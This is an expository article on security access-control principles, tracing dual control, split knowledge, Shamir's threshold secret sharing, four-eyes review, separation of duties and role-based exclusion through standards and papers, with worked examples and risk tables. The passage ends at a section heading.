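The principles still support each other in practice. Requiring two keys does little good if one account gradually collects both, as can happen with the halves of a vault combination. Least privilege is a reason to take the extra key back. It can also limit the second key holder's permissions, so that adding an approver doesn't create another powerful account to steal.

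### Warnings, not rules

Saltzer and Schroeder say that their eight principles are not absolute rules and "serve best as warnings". If a design violates one, the designer should review it carefully to make sure that any resulting trouble is accounted for or unimportant.

The principles can conflict. A second key needs extra machinery to store it, check it and replace it when somebody loses it, while economy of mechanism means keeping machinery to a minimum. The key also gives users another step, which they may try to avoid, and psychological acceptability means choosing protections that people will routinely use. Very fine divisions of privilege cause similar problems. The paper reports that most systems of the time made users specify their protection needs through an intricate interface, and that users had trouble telling whether they had specified the right thing.

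Separation of privilege is also the only one of the eight principles that begins with "where feasible". Least privilege is a rule about what every program and every user *should* do, while separation of privilege is an observation that two keys are better than one. A program with privileges it doesn't need is therefore always worth examining, but a file that opens with one key usually isn't, since most files open that way and their owners would gain little from a second key. The designer has to decide which acts could do enough harm to justify requiring two keys.

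## From 1979: dual control, split knowledge and four-eyes review

A designer who requires two people for an act must also decide what the second person contributes. Under dual control, the second person supplies a second key. Under four-eyes review, the second person judges the first person's work. Under split knowledge, each person supplies part of a secret that neither knows in full.

The most exact rules for dual control and split knowledge concern encryption keys, the long secret numbers that computers use to scramble data. A company that stores card numbers scrambles them with such a key, and anyone who learns the key can read them all. A thief can copy the key without removing it, so the owner may never notice. The two people use their passwords or metal keys to protect this encryption key.

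### Official definitions

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires staff to use both split knowledge and dual control when they handle an unencrypted cryptographic key by hand. Under dual control, no one can put such a key to use alone, because at least one other person must also authenticate. Tasks such as creating, loading, storing or destroying a key likewise take at least two people. Nobody may use another person's password, PIN or key.

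WithPCI's *Split knowledge and dual control for manual key management operations*, which reproduces this part of the standard, also defines split knowledge. Two or more people hold separate components of the encryption key, and each component must convey "no knowledge of other components or of the original cryptographic key". Split knowledge keeps any one person from knowing the whole key, while dual control keeps any one person from using it alone. The Council's glossary, however, treats dividing knowledge of the key as part of dual control whenever people handle a key manually.

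NIST's *split knowledge* glossary entry lists three definitions, which are not equally strict. One, from a 2015 US government glossary for national security systems, requires people or teams to keep separate parts of the information so that none of them "will know the whole data". Another, from NIST's own guidance on encryption keys, requires that if it takes *k* shares to rebuild a key, *k* − 1 shares reveal nothing about it "other than, possibly, its length". Splitting a vault combination in half between two people meets the first definition, because neither knows all of it, but not the second, because each has far fewer combinations left to try.

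The main US text on dual authorization is a control in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue that federal agencies choose their safeguards from. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, a copy of the control, requires an organization to enforce dual authorization for the "privileged commands" or other actions it chooses. Two authorized people must approve a command before it runs. NIST issued a minor release of the catalogue in August 2025 but did not change the control's wording.

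The catalogue also lists two-person control as another name for dual authorization, but NIST elsewhere defines two-person control as "continuous surveillance and control of material at all times" by at least two authorized people. Someone who reads only the name could therefore implement either control. Under dual authorization, a colleague spends a few seconds approving an administrator's dangerous command, while continuous two-person control of a container of weapons material keeps two people beside it all night.

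Microsoft's article on database security similarly recommends "two-person control" or "4 eyes principle" for anyone who means two different people, because its author thinks two devices could satisfy "dual control". The payment-card definition of "dual control" already requires different people, so a bank and a database administrator can disagree about whether one person with a laptop and a phone counts as dual control.

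### Each control without the other

Some actions require two people even though there is no secret to divide. For example, a control in an older version of the NIST catalogue requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records, the logs that show who did what on a computer. An administrator who has been stealing from the company can't delete these records alone, even if both approvers can read them all.

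Split knowledge can exist without dual control too. Suppose three custodians each hold one component of a company's encryption key and enter their components into a server, which assembles the key. A single administrator might then be able to order the server to decrypt a million card numbers without knowing the key. Dual control would require a second person to authenticate that order.

Another weakness is in loading the key. The PCI Security Standards Council warns that an attacker who substitutes their own key for the company's can read everything the company then encrypts with it. A technician who can load keys alone could do this without learning anything about the real key, while the custodians kept guarding components of a key the company no longer used. Two people therefore have to control the loading as well.

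### Why half a key is too much

The payment-card standard does not accept an encryption key that has simply been cut in half and divided between two people. If the key is 128 bits long (a string of 128 ones and zeros), an outsider faces about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, but a custodian who knows 64 of the bits faces only about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A computer that tried a trillion keys a second would get through the custodian's list in about seven months and the outsider's in roughly 10¹⁹ years.

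A respondent on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, describes the usual remedy, in which each component is as long as the key itself. The components combine through an operation called XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. With a key of only four bits, it works like this:

1. The key is 1011. A machine draws a random string, 0110, and gives it to the first custodian.
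2. The machine computes 1011 XOR 0110, which is 1101, and gives that to the second custodian.
3. To rebuild the key, the custodians compute 0110 XOR 1101, which is 1011.

The first custodian knows 0110 but has learned nothing about the key. If the key were 0000, the second component would be 0110, and if it were 1111, the second component would be 1001. Every possible key corresponds to exactly one second component, and the first custodian has no reason to think any key more likely than another.

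The method works for any number of custodians, but it needs every component, so the key is lost if one custodian dies without passing hers on. A medieval church chest also needed every key, but a parish that lost one could always break the chest open.

### Shamir's threshold scheme

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among *n* people so that any *k* of them can recover it but *k* − 1 of them learn nothing about it. This is usually called a *k*-of-*n* threshold scheme. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through one point.

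Suppose the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis. Each person receives one point on the line. Any two people can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. A line through only one person's point could cross the axis at any height, so one point alone doesn't reveal the secret.

Ordinary numbers would give something away. If everyone knew that the slope was positive, each person would know that the secret was lower than their own point. Shamir's scheme therefore uses remainders after division by a prime number, much as a clock uses remainders after division by 12. Here is a 2-of-3 scheme with the prime 17 and the secret 11:

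1. Pick a random slope, say 5. The line is *f*(*x*) = 11 + 5*x*, keeping only remainders after division by 17.
2. Person 1 receives *f*(1) = 16. Person 2 receives *f*(2) = 21, which leaves 4. Person 3 receives *f*(3) = 26, which leaves 9.
3. Persons 1 and 3 meet. Going from 16 to 9 is a change of −7, which is the same as 10 when only remainders count. That is over two steps, so the slope is 5.
4. One step back from person 1's share of 16 gives 16 − 5 = 11, the secret.

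Person 1 alone knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 17. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 16, or 1 with a slope of 15, and so on, and all 17 possible secrets are equally likely. More computing power wouldn't help, because the share alone gives no information about the secret. A real scheme uses a prime larger than the encryption key instead of 17.

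For a higher threshold, the line becomes a curve. The formula for a threshold of *k* is *f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + …, with *k* − 1 as the highest power. The constant term *s* is the secret, and the other coefficients are random. Any *k* points determine the curve, and its value at zero is the secret. A threshold of three uses a parabola, which three points determine, while two points leave exactly one candidate curve for each possible secret.

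### Eleven scientists and 462 locks

Shamir illustrated the need for this with a puzzle. Eleven scientists keep secret documents in a cabinet that must open if and only if at least six of them are present. How many ordinary locks does the cabinet need, and how many keys must each scientist carry?

For any five scientists, there must be at least one lock that none of them can open. Two different groups of five cannot share that lock, because together they include at least six people, none of whom could open it. So the cabinet needs a separate lock for each of the 462 possible groups of five among the eleven scientists.

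Any five of a scientist's ten colleagues are stopped by one lock, a different lock for each group of five. She needs the key to that lock, because the six of them together must be able to open everything. Her ten colleagues form 252 groups of five, so she carries 252 keys, and the eleven scientists carry 2,772 keys between them.

Twenty scientists who required a majority of eleven would need 184,756 locks, and each scientist would need 92,378 keys. Under the threshold scheme, each would need only one share, about as long as the secret. Medieval parishes could build a chest that needed all three keys, but they could hardly have built one that any six of eleven parishioners could open.

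### Shares in practice

Someone who gives up a share may still remember it. For a 2-of-3 scheme with components A, B and C, the PCI Security Standards Council advises that a custodian who once held A should never receive B or C, even after someone else has taken over A. In the example with the prime 17, if person 1 gives up their share but remembers that it was 16, and then receives person 2's share of 4, they could compute the secret alone. A metal key is a little safer, since its former holder needs to have made a copy.

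The remedy is to issue new shares of the same secret. With a new random slope of 8, the line becomes 11 + 8*x*, and the three shares become 2, 10 and 1. Combining the old first share, 16, with the new second share, 10, gives 5 instead of the real secret, 11. But two old shares would still reveal the secret, so the custodians must destroy them.

Because a threshold scheme counts shares rather than people, an organization can give some people more shares than others. *Beyond Separation of Duty* (Li, Wang and Tripunitara, 2005) discusses a rule for issuing checks in which approval needs a total weight of at least three, with a manager counting for two and a supervisor for one. Two managers can approve a check, as can a manager and a supervisor or three supervisors. A company could get the same effect from a threshold scheme by giving each manager two shares and each supervisor one, and requiring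 at least three.

That fits the payment-card industry's separate rules for PINs. Securitm's copy of the *PIN Security Requirements* states that where any three shares can rebuild a key, no individual may have access to more than two. A manager with three shares could rebuild the key alone but would break the rule. Li and colleagues draw the same distinction in their policy notation, which has one symbol for two requirements that a single person may meet and another for two that different people must meet.

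Another limit of the scheme is that a custodian can lie about a share. If person 3 reports 10 instead of 9, the calculation gives a secret of 2, and nothing about that number looks wrong. Person 2's share would expose the lie because it isn't on the resulting line, but if only the minimum number of people take part, there is no spare share to check.

Whoever creates the shares could also keep the secret. This is one reason the payment-card standard requires a company to generate shares inside a secure device or by a recognized industry method. Rebuilding the secret creates a similar danger, because the machine that combines the shares then holds the whole secret.

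*Key Split*, an entry on a Bitcoin education site, describes a format that divides the secret behind a cryptocurrency wallet into shares written as ordinary words. No one can spend the money with a single share. But if two relatives, for example, combine their shares on one laptop, whoever controls the laptop can empty the wallet alone. Split knowledge protects the secret only until the shares are combined, so dual control of spending would need a further safeguard.

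NIST's strictest definition allows for this, since it covers schemes in which each share performs "independent cryptographic operations" as well as those that rebuild the key. In the first kind, each person's computer uses its own share to produce part of a signature, and the parts combine into a valid one. The whole key never exists in one place, so every signature needs enough people to take part.

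### Any two of three, or every key

People who manage encryption keys call this kind of rule "M of N", according to a reader of the Securosis post on least privilege who had worked with them. The reader noted that one equipment maker used "K of N" instead. The church chest was a 3-of-3 rule, the Titan launch keys were 2-of-2, and a rule that any two of three officers can release a payment is 2-of-3. All three satisfy separation of privilege because one key or one officer is never enough. Two copies of the same office key make a 1-of-2 rule, which doesn't satisfy it because either copy opens the door, and the second copy makes theft easier.

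Choosing *k* and *n* means balancing the risk of theft against the risk of lockout. If each key has a 0.01 probability of being stolen in a given period, independently of the others, the probability that two particular keys are both stolen is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

Under a 2-of-3 rule, a thief can succeed with any of three pairs of keys. The probability of getting exactly two keys is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.000297, and the probability of getting all three is 0.000001, for a total of 0.000298. That is about three times the risk under 2-of-2 and about a thirtieth of the risk with a single key.

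Suppose each key holder is absent 5 percent of the time. A 2-of-2 rule needs both holders, so it locks the company out 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent of the time. A 2-of-3 rule locks the company out only when at least two of the three are absent, which happens 0.7 percent of the time. The table gives both figures for several rules.

| Rule | Thief obtains enough keys | Too few holders present |
|---|---|---|
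| One key | 1% | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0001% | 14.3% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 2-of-10 | 0.43% | Practically never |

Going from 2-of-2 to 2-of-3 triples a tiny risk of theft but cuts lockouts by a factor of 13, a trade many companies would accept. A 2-of-10 rule sets the threshold too low for the number of holders. Its risk of theft is 43 times that of 2-of-2 and almost half that of a single key. A company that keeps adding deputies for convenience should also raise the threshold.

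Lockouts also tempt people to share passwords. An officer going on vacation may leave hers with her colleague because he cannot release payments without her. He can then release them alone, even though the rule is still 2-of-2. The payment-card standard forbids this, but adding a third key holder does more to remove the temptation.

### Keys that fail together

The figures for theft in the table depend on the keys being independent, which real keys seldom are, as the Northern Bank robbery showed.

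Suppose each key still has a 0.01 probability of being compromised, but a tenth of those cases come from a shared cause that compromises both keys at once. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.001, which leaves each key with a separate risk of about 0.009. The probability that both keys are compromised separately is 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008. The total probability that both are compromised is therefore about 0.00108, eleven times the figure for independent keys. The second key is still worth having, but it reduces the risk by a factor of about nine instead of a hundred.

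Requiring a third key would hardly help if the shared cause can take all three, because the risk would fall only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. If the keys failed independently, the third would cut the risk by a factor of a hundred, from 0.0001 to 0.000001. Halving the probability of the shared cause, perhaps by giving the two officers different devices and different sources of information, would bring the risk with two keys down to about 0.0006. Reducing what the officers have in common may therefore be an easier way to improve a two-key rule than adding a key.

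These probabilities are invented and are not estimates of how often real keys fail together, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values. When a shared cause is much more likely than a coincidence, adding keys cannot bring the chance of joint failure below the chance of the shared cause.

Absences, however, do less harm when they coincide. If two officers are each away 5 percent of the time, a 2-of-2 rule locks the company out 5 percent of the time if they are always away on the same days, and 9.75 percent if their absences are unrelated. A fixed pair who work the same shifts, like the Air Force's missile crews, therefore give better access than two people with unrelated schedules.

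### Turning a key and judging the work

This arithmetic assumes that a thief must steal the second key, but often the thief can just ask its holder to use it. If someone steals a payments officer's password and submits a false payment, and the second officer approves whatever her colleague sends, the probability of a bad payment is back to about 0.01, even though her own key is secure and technically independent. If she examines each payment and catches three-quarters of the false ones, the probability falls to 0.0025. That is four times better than a single key, but 25 times worse than the 0.0001 calculated for independent keys.

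Four-eyes review is meant to deal with this by having the second person judge the work. Software companies call it code review. A colleague reads a programmer's change before it goes into the shared version of the program, and may find an error, ask for a correction, or refuse the change. If the software enforces the review, the programmer's password alone is not enough to put the change into effect.

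NIST's catalogue comes close to this in its control on system changes, *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*. Two qualified people must approve and implement each change, and both are accountable for the result. Both also need the skill to tell whether the proposed changes are "correct implementations of approved changes". The catalogue's general rule on dual authorization requires only two authorized approvals and does not mention skill.

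In a four-eyes review, the two people judge only whether the work carries out a change that somebody has already decided the organization should make. A reviewer could find the code perfect and still think the change is a bad idea. Companies that want both judgments have to ask for both, and may need different people, since a good programmer isn't always the right person to decide whether customers should be able to erase their accounts.

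The NIST glossary requires each person in a dual authorization to be able to notice an incorrect procedure, which takes more than turning a key but less than judging the work. Titan missile officers needed this ability to authenticate a launch order, but the Air Force did not want them to decide whether a nuclear war was justified. Similarly, a bank officer who checks that a caller used the right code word can spot an impostor but not a genuine customer who has been deceived.

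Giving the second person more discretion can have drawbacks. A reviewer with wide discretion can block good work out of rivalry or caution, or sell their approval. If the second person only has to confirm that a deletion order is genuine, a company can train many people to do it and rotate them freely. Few people can judge a change to a payment system, so the company has fewer substitutes when one of them is ill, and the same pair will review each other's work week after week.

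A reviewer also needs more than a key holder does. She has to see the work, and preferably some evidence that its author did not choose. Her approval has to apply to one exact version, because otherwise the author could change the work after she has approved it. The system must also stop the author from approving his own work through a second account. A key holder needs only the last of these protections, because turning a key is the same act whoever looks at it.

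Reviewers can fail together, just as keys can. Suppose that 20 changes each contain a serious error, and that each reviewer finds three-quarters of the errors. One reviewer misses five. If a second reviewer's mistakes were unrelated to the first's, she would find about four of those five. But the errors the first reviewer misses are usually subtle, and the second may have had the same training and may trust the same misleading comment in the code, so she might find only one.

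Having two people make the same change independently avoids part of this problem, but it takes twice the labor, and two people who follow the same wrong instructions will still produce the same wrong result.

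## 1987 to 2007: separation of duties divides a task among people

Separation of duties divides a task among people, whereas four-eyes review adds a second person to one piece of work. Bookkeepers had long divided work this way, a practice known as internal check. In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, made the practice central to business computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*.

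### Why false records matter more than leaked ones

Clark and Wilson's paper led to a workshop that October. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they argued that data security research had favored confidentiality, which the military needed, at the expense of integrity, which businesses needed. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who shouldn't see it, and integrity means keeping it correct.

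The company that bought the steel loses little if a rival learns that it owes a supplier $80,000, but if somebody enters a debt that doesn't exist, the company may pay it. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, calls fraud and error "by far the dominant security issue" in commercial organizations, though he gives no figures. This is a difference of emphasis, since a company that stores card numbers also worries about leaks.

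Clark and Wilson named two mechanisms for keeping records accurate. One is the well-formed transaction, which lets people change the company's books only by running programs that somebody has certified to leave correct records correct. A program that records an $80,000 payment to a supplier, for example, subtracts that amount from both the bank balance and the debt to the supplier, so the books still balance.

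Balanced books can be false, however. If the steel never arrived, the payment program will still take $80,000 off both figures, because a computer normally can't look inside the warehouse. Separation of duties, the other mechanism, is meant to fill this gap. Clark and Wilson split a purchase into four steps:

1. Order the goods and record the order.
2. Record the invoice when it arrives and check it against the order.
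3. Verify that the goods have arrived and match the invoice.
4. Authorize the payment.

An employee who did all four could invent an order, an invoice and a delivery, and the records would match because he wrote them all. If a warehouse worker records deliveries, the invented steel has no delivery record. The records are reliable only to the extent that the people who write them see different parts of the business and don't conspire.

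Clark and Wilson turned these ideas into nine rules for computer systems. Rule E2 requires the system to keep a list of which user may run which program on which data, and to refuse any other combination. Rule E3 requires it to authenticate every user who tries to run one of these programs.

### Static and dynamic separation

Sandhu describes a payment by check in three steps. A clerk prepares a voucher, a form showing the amount and the account to charge. A supervisor approves it. A different clerk then issues the check, which also debits the account. Sandhu concludes that two clerks and a supervisor would have to collude to commit fraud, although two of them might pass a false voucher in good faith.

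A company can separate the two clerks' duties in two ways. Under static separation, it makes some clerks preparers and others issuers, and no clerk may be both. Under dynamic separation, a clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue checks for others, but may not do both for the same voucher.

The system can enforce static separation just by looking up a clerk's job, but dynamic separation requires a record of who has already handled each voucher. Sandhu based his solution on paper forms, where signatures show who completed each step. He stores the history inside the electronic voucher, so that the list of people who *may* perform each step gradually becomes a record of who did.

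| Stage | Prepare | Approve | Issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New voucher | Any clerk | Any supervisor | Any clerk |
| After preparation | Tom | Any supervisor | Any clerk but Tom |
| After approval | Tom | Dick | Any clerk but Tom |
| After issue | Tom | Dick | Harry |

If Tom tries to issue the check after Dick has approved it, the system finds Tom's name on the voucher and refuses.

Requiring a new person for each entry would not work for the account that the check debits, because an account may have hundreds of debits and credits while the company has only a few dozen clerks. Sandhu therefore lets people change accounts only as a side effect of a step on a voucher, and the system enforces separation on the voucher's steps. The account's history records only who opened and closed it, so the system can stop a supervisor from approving checks on an account he opened.

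According to Sandhu, Clark and Wilson's follow-up paper in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (1989) holds that dynamic separation is so difficult that it should be at most an optional feature. Sandhu disagrees because a voucher seldom has more than about a dozen steps, so its history takes up little space. Nash and Poland proposed a similar scheme in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, also published in 1990, in which each record has a space for the name of whoever performs each type of step. They reported that it was simple to build and very effective in practice, but gave no measurements.

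### Lunch breaks and borrowed passwords

Nash and Poland considered static separation too rigid for most offices. An idle purchasing officer often enters invoices when there is a backlog, and a supervisor may verify a complicated invoice himself. They wrote that an officer never verifies an invoice he entered. They added that a customer would find a supervisor "exceedingly unhelpful" if he refused to answer an inquiry because security rules barred him from clerical work.

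Sandhu similarly wants a supervisor to be able to stand in for a clerk during lunch breaks, vacations or a strike without asking a security administrator. Dynamic separation makes this reasonably safe, because a supervisor who prepares a voucher cannot also approve it. Sandhu warns that letting supervisors do clerks' work without dynamic separation would be extremely dangerous.

But the supervisor may prepare a voucher and then find that no other supervisor is available to approve it. Sandhu gives three remedies. The office can void the voucher and start again, another person can redo the last step, or a clerk back from lunch can take over responsibility for that step, leaving the supervisor free to approve. Nash and Poland propose the second remedy, which they compare to crossing out one signature and adding another. They warn that if the rules leave no way to continue, employees will break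 them by borrowing passwords.

Taking over responsibility is the weakest of these remedies. The clerk adopts figures that the supervisor typed, and if she doesn't compare them with the invoice, the supervisor has in effect prepared and approved his own voucher, even though the system shows two names. Redoing the step is a little better because it gives the clerk a reason to look at the figures.

Sandhu also considered having a program decide whether to approve a payment, for example by checking that the vendor has delivered. An auditing textbook had argued that a single program could then prepare, approve and issue the payment, provided that its programmer didn't use it in production. Sandhu preferred to keep three programs and forbid any one programmer to modify all of them. This prevents one programmer from building a fraud into the whole process, but a programmer who can modify both the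 preparing and issuing programs only has to get past the approving program.

### A device that banks trusted and the criteria rejected

In 1985 the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, its criteria for evaluating secure computers. Theodore Lee and others argued that the book's mechanisms, with small additions, could enforce Clark and Wilson's rules. Nash and Poland objected that Lee's method attached permissions to job roles, not to individuals. If purchasing officers may both enter and verify invoices, a system that checks only roles can't detect when the same officer does both for one invoice. To prevent this, Lee's method would have to bar every purchasing officer from entering invoices.

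Nash and Poland then described a product that fit neither set of rules. The RGL250, made by Racal-Guardata, was a device that authenticated payment instructions between bank branches. A clerk typed in the instruction. Two officers, one from a Green team and one from a Yellow team, checked it on the device's screen and approved it with their passwords. The device calculated an eight-digit code to send with the instruction, and the receiving branch recalculated the code to confirm that the instruction was genuine and unaltered.

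Several thousand of these devices were in use, and bank auditors accepted them. Yet they failed the Orange Book's Class C1, near the bottom of its scale, because C1 required authentication of anyone who interacted directly with the system and clerks didn't have to identify themselves. They broke Clark and Wilson's Rule E3 for the same reason. The banks saw no need to identify the clerks because they held the officers, who did have to log in, responsible for the accuracy of every instruction.

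Under this report's definitions, the Green and Yellow approvals are dual control, because two people must take part before the device produces a single code. They are also four-eyes review, because the officers check the clerk's figures. Nash and Poland call them separation of duty. The device let an officer both type an instruction and approve it, but a colleague from the other team still had to approve it.

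Two managers chose which officers were active each day, with one or two from each team. If each team has six officers and the managers choose one from each at random, a crooked Green officer and a crooked Yellow officer would be active together on one day in 36. The arrangement makes a planned theft harder, but the two would wait only about seven working weeks on average. Small branches had a further weakness because the manufacturer suggested that a manager could also serve as an authorizing officer under a second identity, which relied on outside controls to expose any abuse.

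### Mutually exclusive roles

By the 1990s, companies were increasingly managing permissions through role-based access control, in which an administrator assigns permissions to roles, such as Accounting or Warehouse, and assigns roles to people. In *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* (1997), Kuhn examined when such a system keeps duties separate. His safety condition is that no one user has all the privileges needed to complete a protected task.

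The usual method is to declare two roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody may hold both. Kuhn showed that this isn't enough if other roles carry the same privileges. Suppose Buyer and Payer are mutually exclusive, and a Payer can both approve and release payments. If the Auditor role can also approve payments and the Night Operator role can release them, one employee who is Buyer, Auditor and Night Operator has all the privileges the company meant to divide between Buyer and Payer. The system detects no violation because she doesn't hold the Payer role.

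Kuhn proved that the condition holds if administrators enforce exclusion when they assign roles and if no other role carries any privilege of an exclusive role. The proof assumes that the company has divided the task's privileges among exclusive roles. The second requirement rules out a "root" role that inherits every other role, since it would combine the exclusive ones. Many computers have an administrator account of this kind.

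A weaker version, run-time exclusion, lets one person hold both roles but not use them in the same session. Kuhn thought it suitable for organizations too small to divide jobs strictly, with audits afterwards to catch abuses. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (an extended version of a 2004 conference paper), points out that run-time exclusion does not enforce separation of duties, because an employee can log in as Buyer, place an order, log out, then log in as Payer and pay for it.

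They argue that run-time exclusion really serves least privilege, because it limits what a person can do at any one moment. It could keep an employee from paying by accident while ordering, or limit what a malicious program could do during one session. The American standard for role-based access control nevertheless calls it "dynamic separation of duty". But Sandhu's dynamic separation tracks the voucher's history across sessions and would stop her.

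### A count of people

Li and colleagues separated the goal, which is to involve enough people, from mutually exclusive roles, which are one way to reach it. They defined the goal exactly. A policy names *n* permissions that a sensitive task requires and a number *k*, which is more than 1 and at most *n*. The system is safe if no *k* − 1 users together have all *n* permissions. In symbols, for every choice of *k* − 1 users,

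perms(*u*₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(*u*ₖ₋₁) ⊉ {*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ}.

The symbol ∪ combines the users' permissions, and ⊉ means the combined set does not contain everything on the right. Kuhn's condition is the case *k* = 2.

Suppose a purchase needs permission 1 to order, permission 2 to record the delivery and permission 3 to pay. Ann has {1, 2}, Ben has {2, 3} and Cy has {1}. For *k* = 2, the test is whether any one person has all three. Ann can't pay, Ben can't order, and Cy can only order, so the system is safe. For *k* = 3, the test is whether any two people have all three between them.

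| Pair | Combined permissions | Can they finish the purchase? |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 1, 2, 3 | Yes |
| Ann and Cy | 1, 2 | No |
| Ben and Cy | 1, 2, 3 | Yes |

If any two people can complete the task together, the system is unsafe for *k* = 3. So when the task requires three permissions, nobody can have two of them, because that person would need only one partner to complete it.

The company could remove permission 2 from Ann and permission 3 from Ben. The system would then pass for *k* = 3, but only because nobody could pay. A safety check therefore needs to be paired with a check that the work can still get done.

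The definition also covers only people's current permissions. In an example from Li and colleagues, an employee, Bob, places an order. The company then replaces his permission to order with permission to pay, and he pays for his own order. He never had both permissions at once, and the system passed every check. The company can prevent this by closing all open orders before it changes someone's permissions, or by keeping a history, as dynamic separation does.

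### Why the direct check is hard

With *k* = 2, a computer checks each employee in turn. With larger values, it may have to check groups. A company with 1,000 employees has 499,500 pairs to check for *k* = 3 and about 41 billion groups of four for *k* = 5. Better methods can skip many groups, but Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete, a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

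To show that a system is unsafe, it is enough to name *k* − 1 people whose combined permissions cover the task. There may be no similarly short proof that a system is safe, because every group of *k* − 1 people must lack at least one needed permission. Li and colleagues proved that checking safety is hard by relating it to set covering, a problem already known to be hard. Set covering asks whether *B* sets from a larger collection can together contain every item on a list. If each item is a permission, each set is one employee's permissions, and *k* is *B* + 1, the system is unsafe exactly when *B* sets cover the list. A fast general check for safety would therefore also solve set covering.

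The difficulty grows steeply only with *k*. Rules that require two or three people are easy to check directly, and the examples in this literature rarely require more. The proof matters mainly to organizations with long tasks and high values of *k*.

Mutually exclusive roles take less computation to check. When an administrator gives someone a new role, the system only has to compare that person's roles with the list of forbidden combinations. It doesn't have to check what she could do together with her colleagues.

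But someone still has to check that the forbidden combinations achieve the goal. Li and colleagues proved that this check is coNP-complete as well, even when each constraint covers only two roles and the goal is only to stop one person from completing the task alone. The checker must determine whether any permitted combination of roles gives one person all the permissions the task needs, as Buyer, Auditor and Night Operator did.

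However, the company has to repeat this check only when it changes what a role can do, not every time it hires or transfers somebody. Companies also have far fewer roles than people. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. Existing software can usually solve the problem quickly once it is translated into a standard logic puzzle. Li and colleagues think generating the constraints from the goal is even more promising, because the constraints are then correct from the start, but they acknowledge that a firm comparison would need data from real systems.

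Exclusive roles can also forbid safe arrangements. One of their examples requires at least three people for Clark and Wilson's four steps, and different people for ordering and paying. To enforce this, they forbid anyone to hold two of the roles Warehouse, Accounting and Finance. They also forbid anyone in Engineering or Quality, the roles that can order, to hold Finance. Suppose Dan works in both Warehouse and Accounting, so he checks deliveries and invoices, while Eve orders and Fay pays. The purchase still needs all three people, but the constraints would forbid Dan to hold both roles.

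### How separation of duties relates to the other controls

A small firm may have one bookkeeper who enters bills, approves them, pays them and reconciles the bank statement. If her job includes every step, she has no unnecessary permissions, so least privilege holds and an auditor who checked only for excess permissions would find nothing wrong. Separation of duties fails, whether the policy requires two people or more, because she can complete the task alone.

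A company can also separate duties without enforcing least privilege, for example if Tom, Dick and Harry properly divide the work on every voucher but can each read the whole company's medical records.

Separation of duties also doesn't guarantee that any single act needs two keys. Suppose each step needs only one key, so the payments officer can send money to any supplier with his password alone, although company policy requires him to check for an order and a delivery record first. He has only one of the three permissions, so the system passes the formal safety test for *k* = 2, but he can still steal $80,000 without help.

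The test fails here because the task requires all *n* permissions only if the software blocks payment until an order and a delivery are recorded. In Sandhu's system, the check can't go out until the voucher has two earlier names on it, so issuing the check effectively requires three people's approval, and separation of privilege applies to that step. Whether a divided task satisfies separation of privilege therefore depends on whether a program enforces the order of the steps. Li and colleagues blur this distinction by treating separation of privilege as an early name for separation of duty.

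The formal rule also counts users regardless of whether they can fail separately. Ann and Ben count as two even if they are married, share a laptop or take orders from the same dishonest manager. If Ann has a second account under another name, a system that counts accounts will count her twice, much as the RGL250 would recognize one manager under two identities. Li and colleagues also assume that one permission never lets a user obtain another. An administrator who can assign roles breaks this assumption, because he can give himself any permission he lacks.

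### Who the people must be

Counting people also says nothing about their qualifications. A rule that needs two people to approve a payment accepts two trainees. One remedy is to attach a role to each step, as Sandhu does by requiring a supervisor for approval. Wang and Li, in *Direct Static Enforcement of High-Level Security Policies*, published in 2007, instead use an algebra that states requirements for the whole group, without specifying who does which step. This expression requires two clerks and a third person who is either a treasurer or a manager:

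Clerk ⊗ Clerk ⊗ (Treasurer ⊔ Manager)

The symbol ⊗ means that different people must meet the requirements on either side of it, and ⊔ means "or". Two clerks, Tom and Harry, and a treasurer, Jane, together satisfy the expression. Three clerks don't, unless one is also a treasurer or a manager. Tom and Jane alone don't either, even if Jane is both a clerk and a treasurer, because she can meet only one of the requirements.

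The algebra can also name or exclude individuals. For example, it can require any two of Alice, Bob and Carl, or a manager who isn't an accountant.

Assigning permissions is not enough to enforce some of these rules. For example, a company might want everyone involved in a task to be an accountant. If two accountants can do the task together, they can still do it when a salesman joins them, however their permissions are arranged. The system would have to track who took part in each case. A company also cannot require three people for a task that needs only two permissions, because two people, one with each permission, can always complete it. It would first have to divide the task further.

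Checking an expression is harder than checking a simple count. Wang and Li proved that it is intractable in general, but they found restricted kinds of expression that a computer can check quickly. These kinds exclude ⊗, the symbol that requires different people.

The algebra treats a role as a named set of people, so a company could define one role for the finance director's staff and another for everyone who doesn't report to her, and require one person from each to approve a payment. The director then couldn't get a payment approved just by ordering two of her subordinates to approve it.

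## 2002 to 2026: how the terms came to be confused

Two works from 2002 used the name "separation of privilege", or a close variant, for different rules. A textbook by the computer scientist Matt Bishop equated the principle with separation of duties. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, 2002) used "separation of privileges" for splitting a program so that most of it runs without special rights, which is an application of least privilege. Standards bodies, teachers and security advisers have since repeated both uses.

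### Two conditions or two people

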